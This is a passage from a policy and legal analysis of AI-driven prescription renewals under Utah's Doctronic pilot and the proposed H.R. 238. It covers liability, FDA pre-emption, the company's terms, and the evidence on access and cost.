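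The rule could also protect the AI's developer. If the AI only advises a doctor, the developer may be able to meet its duty by warning the doctor about the AI's limits. If the AI advises patients directly, Etkin and Joralemon argue that this protection no longer applies. Their analysis excludes Utah's programme, which fits neither situation neatly. Once full review ends, each Doctronic renewal would carry a doctor's name, but that doctor might never see the case. A court should not treat such a doctor as an intermediary, because someone who never sees the patient's answers can't adapt a warning to them.

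### How the FDA route affects the right to sue

The 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. A lawsuit under state law can count as such a requirement, because a verdict that a design was unsafe in effect orders the company to change it. In that case, federal law overrides the claim, a result lawyers call pre-emption.

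In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared under section 510(k). The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, largely because the FDA had checked that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device and had not imposed specific requirements on its design. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter with premarket approval burst in a patient's artery. The Court threw out the main claims because the FDA had reviewed that device's safety in detail and the manufacturer couldn't change the design without permission.

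The evidence the FDA demands of an AI prescriber could therefore determine whether an injured patient can sue its maker:

- **510(k) clearance.** Most claims would survive.
- **De Novo classification.** The answer is uncertain. The FDA does review safety, and its special controls could count as specific federal requirements. A claim that the AI should have demanded a newer blood test than the controls required would be especially vulnerable.
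- **Premarket approval.** Most claims about the design or warnings would fail.
- **Emergency use authorisation.** A separate law, the PREP Act, could block almost all claims if the health secretary issued a declaration covering the AI.

Patients can still sue the maker of an approved device for breaking FDA requirements. If the company installed an update without the FDA permission it needed, a patient harmed by that update would have a much better case. The patient would need to know which version handled the prescription, so the company should have to keep that information.

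Courts have mostly dealt with software as part of a larger device, such as a pacemaker or an insulin pump. They have generally applied the same test to faults in code and hardware, asking how the FDA had reviewed the device. No court seems to have decided whether pre-emption protects an AI that makes treatment decisions by itself.

*Riegel* would be much harsher on patients if applied to an AI prescriber. Patients whom *Riegel* stops from suing a catheter's maker can still sue a doctor who used the catheter carelessly. With an autonomous prescriber there may be no doctor to sue, and a claim that the AI chose the wrong drug is hard to separate from a claim about its design. Doctronic's patients in Utah probably don't face this obstacle, because the company has announced no FDA authorisation. H.R. 238 would require authorisation, and could leave patients with fewer legal rights against an AI's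 maker than they have in Utah now.

### What Utah's agreement and Doctronic's terms provide

Utah's agreement preserves patients' right to seek any legal remedy from Doctronic and requires the company to cover any claims against the two state offices that signed it. The agreement doesn't require insurance, but the company must have enough money to run the service responsibly.

Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its malpractice policy covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. Insurance can't set that standard by itself, because it pays only when someone is legally liable. Sheppard Mullin thinks the coverage may still influence how courts assign responsibility.

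In an August 2026 article, Jaiswal and colleagues argued that automation blurs responsibility. When a doctor wrongly renews a drug, the patient can seek redress from a named clinician who is licensed, insured and overseen by a board. In Utah, responsibility for the AI's renewals is spread across the developer, a contracted doctor, a state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. According to Nonalgorithmic, the researchers reported that those terms denied any physician–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

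The first of those criticisms is now out of date. Doctronic (2024) denied any such relationship, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* noted in March 2026 that the company's terms disclaimed liability. But a June 2026 copy of Doctronic's *Terms of Service* had new language for Utah renewals, so the paper was probably describing an earlier version. In late November, the terms stated that each renewal creates a relationship with the named doctor and "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not the doctor reviews it.

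The other two criticisms still apply:

- **Damages.** For its free chatbot, Doctronic limits its liability to $200 or what the user paid in the past six months, whichever is greater. For Utah renewals, the limit is whatever its insurance covers, but the terms don't give the amount. They also exclude punitive damages as far as the law allows.
- **Arbitration.** Patients must take most disputes with the company to a private arbitrator, one patient at a time. They can opt out by writing to an address in San Francisco within 30 days of registering or accepting the terms. Small claims can still go to court.

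The 30-day limit is too short for prescriptions that can last 90 days. A patient who bleeds in the seventh week will usually have missed the deadline. Utah has its own rules for arbitration agreements between patients and health care providers, including a right to cancel. But the terms invoke a federal arbitration law that overrides many state restrictions. Courts are also often reluctant to enforce limits on liability for medical care.

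Jaiswal and colleagues also objected that the agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Patients could still get some of this information because the agreement leaves privacy law in place and Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision. But an injured patient needs a record of the AI's questions, the patient's answers and the pharmacy data to prove a mistake. The state had little reason to waive the duty for a service that had promised to keep a log anyway.

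### One bleed, four defendants

Suppose Doctronic's trial has reached the stage where doctors check only a sample of renewals. A 74-year-old patient takes apixaban, and another doctor has recently prescribed naproxen, a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. The AI receives pharmacy data that includes the naproxen but renews the apixaban, and no doctor sees the order. Three weeks later the patient has a severe stomach bleed and spends ten days in hospital.

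The patient's claim against Doctronic looks strong on the facts, because the AI had the information it needed. To prove negligence, the patient would have to show that the company designed, tested or maintained the system carelessly. Brookings describes a similar burden for patients who sue the makers of drug-interaction software. Evidence that doctors had flagged earlier renewals for the same problem would help a lot, because it would show that the company knew about it. A defective-design claim might not require proof of carelessness, but only if the court treated the AI as a product. Either way, an arbitrator would probably decide the claim, and the insurance limit might reduce the award.

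The named doctor is easier to sue. Doctors are the most obvious target when medical software contributes to an injury, according to CLM's *The Doctor Is Operational*, and the central question is likely to be whether relying on the software fell below the standard of care. Doctronic's terms make it hard for this doctor to deny owing the patient a duty. The doctor could argue that sampling was part of a state-approved programme, but Utah's promise not to discipline the doctor doesn't bar a lawsuit. The arbitration clause is between the patient and the company, so the claim against the doctor might stay in court. Utah generally sends malpractice claims to a prelitigation panel first, under a statute published by Counsel Stack.

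This arrangement gives the patient someone to sue, but it may be unfair to the doctor, who could face a malpractice judgment over a decision made entirely by software. Doctors have reason to ask who would pay for their defence before they agree to be the named doctor for such a service.

The pharmacy's liability depends on what it knew. In *Schaerrer v. Stewart's Plaza Pharmacy* (2003), Utah's Supreme Court extended the learned intermediary rule to pharmacists, who generally don't have to warn patients about a drug's ordinary risks because the doctor does. That reasoning is less convincing when no doctor has reviewed the prescription. The court held in a later case that the rule doesn't excuse a pharmacist's own negligence. If the same pharmacy had dispensed the naproxen and its staff had dismissed an interaction warning, the patient would have a decent claim.

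A claim against the state of Utah would almost certainly fail, because Utah law generally gives the government immunity from claims over its decisions to issue licences, permits and similar approvals. The state's agreement with Doctronic also says that it isn't an endorsement of the company's AI.

Under Utah law, each defendant generally pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury decided that Doctronic was 70% responsible and the doctor 30%, the patient couldn't collect Doctronic's share from the doctor. But Doctronic's terms specify New York law, so the parties might also argue about which state's rule applies.

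If H.R. 238 were in force and the AI prescribed in its own name, no doctor would need to be on the order, so the patient would lose the easiest defendant to sue. If the AI had premarket approval, a claim over its design might fail as well. The patient might then be able to sue only the pharmacy, which had the smallest part in the decision.

### Proposals for assigning responsibility

The simplest proposal is to make the company liable. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* reports that Digital Diagnostics assumes liability for the performance of IDx-DR, its AI that looks for diabetic eye disease, and that American Medical Association policy now requires this for autonomous AI. This precedent shows that a company can accept liability and still sell the product, though reading one kind of image creates far fewer risks than renewing prescriptions for almost 200 drugs.

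The main objection to making the company pay for every harm is that patients can be harmed even when the prescriber makes no mistake. Some people bleed on correctly prescribed apixaban, and a company that had to pay for every bleed would probably stop offering the drug. A state could solve this by holding the company liable for its AI as an employer is liable for an employee. The company would pay if a competent doctor would not have issued the prescription, and the patient wouldn't have to prove a flaw in the code. Federal law might override that rule for an AI with premarket approval, but Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence to H.R. 238 that preserves state claims over AI prescriptions.

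Compulsory insurance would help ensure that the company could pay damages. Doctronic's policy is voluntary, and a start-up without insurance could go bankrupt after one large award. The $50,000 surety bond in Idaho's failed bill might not have covered one long hospital stay.

Insurers may struggle to price coverage for AI prescribing. Some already offer AI coverage, which may distinguish FDA-approved tools from experimental ones (Medical Economics, 2025). But most have seen few claims specific to AI, Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025). One software error could also injure hundreds of patients before anyone noticed, far more than a careless doctor usually harms. A policy with a fixed total limit might therefore run out after the first few claims.

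Compensating injured patients could cost more than cheap renewals bring in. Suppose compensation for a serious injury averages $300,000. If the AI wrongly caused one such injury in every 10,000 renewals, the company would need to set aside $30 per renewal, more than seven times Doctronic's $4 fee. The entire fee would cover compensation only if the AI caused no more than one such injury in every 75,000 renewals. This is a good argument for compulsory insurance, because an uninsured company could charge $4 and leave patients to bear the rest of the cost.

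A licence that the state can revoke would restore some of the discipline that doctors face. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect already given a medical licence to something that isn't human. According to an editorial summarised by JAMA Internal Medicine (2025), licences could let oversight adapt as AI becomes more complex, but states would have to define who is responsible and find regulators with enough expertise.

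Revoking an AI's licence is also a blunt penalty. If 50,000 patients relied on one AI, shutting it down overnight could leave many of them without medicine, so a regulator might hesitate even with good reason to act. The licence should therefore allow smaller penalties, such as barring the AI from prescribing a particular drug or requiring doctors to review every order again. It should cover the company as well as the software, so that the company couldn't escape a bad record by releasing the same system under a new name.

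## Whether AI prescribing would widen access and cut costs

An AI prescriber that sometimes made mistakes could still do more good than harm if it got medicine to enough people who would otherwise go without. How many it could help depends on why they go without. Some people can't renew a prescription in time, but more forget to take their medicine, and others can't afford it or don't want it.

### The supporters' argument

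The case for AI prescribing rests on four claims:

1. Many patients go without medicine because clinicians are scarce or expensive.
2. Much of prescribing is routine.
3. AI can do the routine part safely and cheaply.
4. The law is what prevents it.

Schweikert, the most direct about the law, said in a statement to MedPage Today that it was "imperative we make this technology legal". He listed better drug adherence (patients taking their medicine as prescribed) among the benefits of technology. He also cited the federal debt in an earlier interview, saying that technology had to help "bend the borrowing and debt curve" and that AI could make government "better, faster, cheaper".

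Utah officials and Doctronic focus more on delays. The Utah Department of Commerce said at the launch that faster renewals could prevent lapses in treatment and avoidable hospital visits. Officials expect the biggest savings in time and money in rural areas, which have few doctors, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*.

People around the Cicero Institute complain mainly about prices and about professions being protected from competition. In *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, a white paper on the blog of Cicero's founder Joe Lonsdale, Caliri and Kennedy write that AI is changing every part of life except the doctor's office, where only the copayment changes. In *AI and Health Care*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Singer (2026) blame medical licensing for an "artificial shortage" of primary care.

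Utah's results are too few to show whether AI is safe enough, but there are figures to test the rest of the argument.

### How scarce prescribers are

The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The low end of the association's range is 13,500. The projection covers all specialties, including surgery, where having AI renew routine prescriptions would do little to ease a shortage.

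Doctronic cites an average wait of about 26 days for a doctor's appointment in major US cities, and more than 45 days in some markets, but those figures are for new patients. Patients who already have a doctor can usually request a prescription renewal by phone or message, so the long waits matter most to people with no regular doctor. National estimates of that group range from 9.7% to about 25% of adults, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

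The health law scholar Michelle Mello, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, expects access problems to get worse as rural clinicians become scarcer and the government cuts back Medicaid and insurance subsidies. Mello also points out that doctors aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, so they have little reason to answer quickly.

### How much prescribing is routine

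Utah's launch announcement put renewals at "roughly 80% of all medication activity" but gave no source and did not define "medication activity". The figure probably includes refills, which need no new decision from a prescriber. A patient whose prescription allows three refills collects the drug four times before needing a new prescription. If the whole 80% followed that pattern, only a quarter of it, or about 20% of all medication activity, would need a prescriber's renewal.

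The 80% figure has also been misreported. Pharmacy Times' *Bots, Prescriptions, and P(doom)* (2026) says that Doctronic's pilot itself covers about 80% of medication activity, which can't be right because the pilot completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months.

Even if the 80% figure is unreliable, many renewals are routine, because treatment for a stable chronic condition often changes little from year to year. But renewals are a small part of what doctors decide. In *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, the physician Saag writes that most medical decisions involve new symptoms and judgement calls, and doesn't expect a quick move from renewals to fully autonomous care. H.R. 238 would cover both kinds of decision, so evidence that renewals are routine supports only part of the bill.

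### Where the $100 billion comes from

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, said in Utah's announcement that patients' failure to take medicine as prescribed causes more than $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. The announcement gave no source, but Managed Healthcare Executive attributes the figure to the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Utah AI office's memorandum of May 2026 puts the cost at $100–300 billion, citing Iuga and McGuire's *Adherence and health care costs* (2014).

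That paper is a review, so its estimates come from earlier work. A similar estimate, $106 billion a year, comes from Express Scripts, according to the trade magazine MM&M. Express Scripts manages drug benefits and sells home delivery, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. It is unclear whether Oskowitz's number can be traced to this estimate.

The estimated cost of missed medicine varies threefold, so it is a weak basis for promising savings. The estimate also covers every reason people miss medicine, and AI renewal can address only some of them. People who skip their tablets may also be sicker or poorer than those who don't, in which case some of the extra cost would remain even if they took every dose.

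Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive that being unable to get a prescription renewed "is thought to account for about 30%" of the total. That would be $30 billion a year. Neither he nor the article gave a source for the estimate.

### Why people miss their medicine

Surveys of patients come closest to testing Pavelle's 30%. *Unintentional non-adherence to chronic prescription medications*, published in 2012, reports on 24,017 people who said they were still taking their medicine. In the previous six months, 62% had forgotten a dose and 37% had run out at least once. About 18% had skipped doses to make the medicine last longer, which suggests price was a problem for many of them.

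Patients who ran out may still have had a valid prescription but not collected their refills, or not been able to afford them. The 37% is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many of these people went without because nobody renewed the prescription.

*Relationship between Medication Use and Cardiovascular Disease Health Outcomes* (2011) asked participants in the Jackson Heart Study, which follows African American adults in Mississippi, why they missed medicine. They could give more than one reason:

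| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| In a hurry and forgot | 47% |
| Thought they could manage without it | 24% |
| The medicine wasn't available to them | Over 20% |
| It made them feel bad | 19% |
| Cost | Over 18% |

Only "not available" could plausibly include many lapsed prescriptions, but it would also include drugs that were out of stock and patients who lacked transport. *AI-Aided Prescription Renewal Pilot Project Covers Safety Bases* (2026), an article by Independent Women, an advocacy group that supports the trial, gives a more direct figure from a poll it doesn't name. Of the patients who had not followed their medication schedules, 20% had failed to renew early enough to avoid a gap.

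Express Scripts attributed 69% of cases in which patients didn't take their medicine as prescribed to forgetting it or failing to refill it, 16% to cost and 15% to clinical concerns, according to Drug Topics' *Express Scripts develops predictive model*. Because the 69% combines forgetting with failing to refill, it doesn't show how many of these patients an AI prescriber could help. It might help someone whose prescription has expired, but it can't make them take the medicine.

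These surveys measure how many people are affected rather than how much is spent, so they can't disprove Pavelle's claim. A small group with long gaps in treatment could account for a large share of hospital costs. But 30% looks high, because it would have to come from only some of a group that makes up perhaps a fifth to a third of patients.

In their 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gerke, Cohen and Parikh asked whether the Utah trial "targets a clinically meaningful problem", according to extracts in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. They acknowledged that automated refill programmes for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes drugs have meaningfully improved adherence. But patients also miss doses because of poor health literacy, complicated drug schedules, cost, side effects and psychological or social problems, which renewal alone does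 not fix, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems*.

The evidence from refill programmes may not apply to Doctronic either. Automatic refills reach patients who forget to ask, but Doctronic's patients have to request one themselves. David Nau, the Ohio pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that many patients learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them, and that the pharmacy will probably still contact their usual doctor. Patients without internet access can't use the service at all.

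A service that is always open could prevent a gap in treatment for a patient who notices on a Saturday night that only two tablets are left. Utah hasn't shown how often this happens in its trial of Doctronic. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it did "not yet have robust evidence on benefits", only anecdotes about conveniences such as service in several languages. The office could get better evidence by using the pharmacy records Doctronic already checks to compare how many days each patient had tablets available before and after joining.

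### Who would save money

Saag compares Doctronic's $4 renewal with a $39 video visit. The difference shrinks over a year because each Doctronic renewal lasts at most 90 days, so a year of renewals costs at least $16. If the AI approves only 30 days at a time, the annual cost is about $48, more than one video visit with a doctor who prescribes for the whole year. Patients whose own practice renews their drugs for free would save no money, though they might save time.

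Clinics could save more, since prescription renewals are largely unpaid work for them. Doctors could spend the time saved on patients with harder problems, which would widen access indirectly.

The federal savings are much less certain. *Congressman Introduces Bill That Would Allow AI To Replace Your Doctor* (2025), an article reposted on Rep. David Schweikert's website, quotes a Schweikert press release that puts the possible savings from AI at $200–360 billion a year, or 5–10% of health spending. The estimate covers AI throughout health care, and the article gives no separate figure for prescribing.

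AI prescribing might raise federal spending at first, because Medicare would pay for more drugs if more patients renewed their prescriptions. Medicare would save money overall only if the extra drugs prevented enough hospital stays to offset their cost. That is plausible for a cheap drug that prevents strokes, but much less so for an expensive one with modest benefits.

### The case from doctors and pharmacists

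The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to taking doctors out of prescribing decisions. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Politico that AI had "limitless opportunity" in medicine but posed serious risks "without physician input". The AMA has also warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to ABC News.

AMA policy is that, with few exceptions, medical decisions should have a "qualified human in the loop", defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI. Tyroch (2026) wanted to go further in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. It cites H.R. 238 and asks the AMA to draft model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing. This was one member's proposal, and the AMA's October 2026 framework is noticeably more flexible, as it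 contemplates permitting AI to work in a defined clinical role.

The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, holds that AI should "complement, not supplant" doctors. In a June 2026 letter to Utah's medical board, it applied this position to prescription renewals and gave three main reasons to keep a doctor involved: a renewal request may reveal a worsening illness or a complication of the drug, an AI's agreement with doctors doesn't prove that it is safe without them, and an AI might wrongly refuse renewals or work less well for groups that already get poor care. The college accepted that AI could reduce paperwork and speed up care.

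Mello adds that doctors let prescriptions expire partly to bring patients in, and use the visit to check for other problems. Losing those visits would be a drawback. But letting a prescription for blood-pressure tablets run out is a harsh way to get someone to a check-up, and it works worst for patients who can't get an appointment. An AI could renew the prescription and book the visit as well.

Pharmacists raise some of the same objections as doctors. Mohamed Jalloh, a pharmacist on the editorial board of *Drug Topics*, said it would not be prudent to let AI authorise renewals, especially of psychiatric drugs, which may need adjusting after a sudden event in the patient's life. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a 2026 editorial, accepts supervised use in selected settings but argues that current evidence "does not justify autonomous prescribing". It calls for pharmacists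 to oversee such systems.

Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he didn't consider using AI to renew prescriptions "necessarily a risky or even impressive task". He was more concerned that AI might become the default for people on Medicaid while wealthier patients kept their doctors and longer visits.

### Whether doctors are protecting their incomes

Adam Meier, Cicero's director for health policy, attributes much of the resistance to "economic interests" and to worries about jobs. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, replies that the risks to patients are real, citing blood thinners in patients who develop stomach ulcers.

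The AMA's record gives Meier's charge some support. The association has joined 80 physician organisations in opposing a federal bill that would let pharmacists evaluate and treat patients for a range of illnesses, according to the American Medical Association's *Physician-led care is best prescription for health of nation* (2025). Doctors resist human competitors as well as software. But the AMA says it opposes the bill because pharmacists lack the training, and a group that sincerely believed this would also oppose it.

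Income is also a poor explanation for opposition to AI renewals in particular, since doctors often renew prescriptions without charging. Some would lose paid visits, but many would just have less unpaid work. AI that diagnosed illnesses and started treatment would threaten their incomes much more.

Supporters of AI prescribing, like its opponents, are suspected of having financial motives. Utah's medical board urged the state not to let "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to patients. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing answered that the state had no interest in any company's finances. Doctronic does have a financial interest, and Downing suggested that patients should ask whether such a company also sells to insurers, who may care more about drug spending than health. None of these motives determines who is right about an unsafe renewal, and Smith's ulcer example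 would be just as strong if it came from a salaried doctor with nothing to lose.

### What the public wants

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. About three in ten thought AI could improve access to care. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022 about AI's effect on patients' health. Pasquini (2026), in a web summary, reports that 47% expected AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them.

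A November survey appears more favorable to AI. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI contributing to their care as long as humans oversee it, and that doctors are less comfortable than patients. This conflicts with the Pew survey less than it seems to, because Pew's respondents were also fairly open to AI when a human reviews its work.

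The results are a warning for supporters of unsupervised prescribing, but both surveys covered AI much more broadly than renewing a prescription for a drug the patient already takes. People who struggle to get care may also see AI prescribing differently. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care. That may mean AI works well for them, or only that they have fewer alternatives.

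### Cheap prescriptions and unnecessary drugs

Easier renewal helps patients who need their medicine, but it also keeps others on drugs they should stop. Gerke and colleagues warn that AI renewals with no defined end point could remove the conversations in which doctors cut back prescriptions for patients who take too many medicines.

Doctronic's list includes proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. A doctor might prescribe one for eight weeks to treat heartburn, and the patient might keep renewing it for three years. At each renewal, the patient could truthfully report that the drug works and causes no trouble. A check for side effects and interactions would find nothing wrong, even though the patient may no longer need the drug. A company that charges per renewal also earns nothing extra by suggesting that the patient try stopping.

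Doctronic limits consecutive renewals, so a doctor should eventually ask whether the patient still needs the drug. The state could also require the AI to record why the patient started each drug and how long the treatment was meant to last, and to escalate the case when that time is up.

Initial prescriptions would carry a bigger risk of overuse. Pavelle hopes AI will soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections, which are usually treated with antibiotics. If a prescription costs a few dollars and takes minutes, more people with ordinary sore throats will ask for one. Unnecessary antibiotics can harm the patient and help resistant bacteria spread. An AI that required a positive strep test might be stricter than a hurried doctor, but a company competing for customers would have a reason to relax that rule.

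### Remedies that need no AI prescriber

Longer prescriptions are the simplest alternative. Pharmacy Times' *More than half of patients in many disease states are non-adherent* lists 90-day supplies and automatic renewals among the remedies for missed medicine. A doctor who writes a year of refills for lisinopril spares the patient three of Doctronic's 90-day renewals. The drawback, which hardly matters for hay fever tablets, is that nobody has to ask about side effects or pregnancy during that year, whereas the AI would check at each renewal.

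Pharmacists could renew many drugs themselves. Harry Travis, a pharmacy consultant, described Utah pharmacists who can't renew a patient's drug and instead offer the patient a phone to talk to "the AI doc". In Idaho, he said, the pharmacist could write the prescription. Most states already let pharmacists give an emergency refill when they can't reach the prescriber, and only Arizona and Oklahoma restrict these refills to declared emergencies. Nau thinks pharmacists should have at least as much power to renew prescriptions as an AI that knows less about the patient.

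For a stable patient on lisinopril, a pharmacist seems a better prescriber than an AI, because a pharmacist can take a blood pressure reading on the spot. States would have to change their laws to allow this, as they would for an AI under H.R. 238. However, an AI is available at all hours and can serve towns with no pharmacy, where patients get their drugs by mail.

Selling a drug over the counter removes the need for prescription renewals. The FDA approved a daily contraceptive pill for over-the-counter sale in 2023. This approach suits only drugs that people can choose and use safely by themselves, which rules out apixaban and probably lisinopril. It can also cost patients more, because insurance often doesn't cover drugs bought without a prescription.

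The closest substitute for an AI prescriber is an AI that drafts orders for a clinician to sign. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* describes this arrangement as the alternative to full autonomy, with the doctor able to accept, change or veto each proposal. The AI could still question the patient at midnight, check the pharmacy records and have the order ready by morning. A telehealth company could supply the doctor for patients who have none. This arrangement also requires no change to section 503(b).

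Utah's trial has worked in much the same way so far, with a doctor authorising every renewal and patients paying $4, so any access it has provided has not depended on autonomous prescribing. Removing the doctor would save perhaps two minutes of work and some hours of waiting per renewal. That would matter very little at a few hundred renewals a year, but at a few million it could free the equivalent of dozens of full-time doctors for other patients, if the AI was safe enough to work without them.
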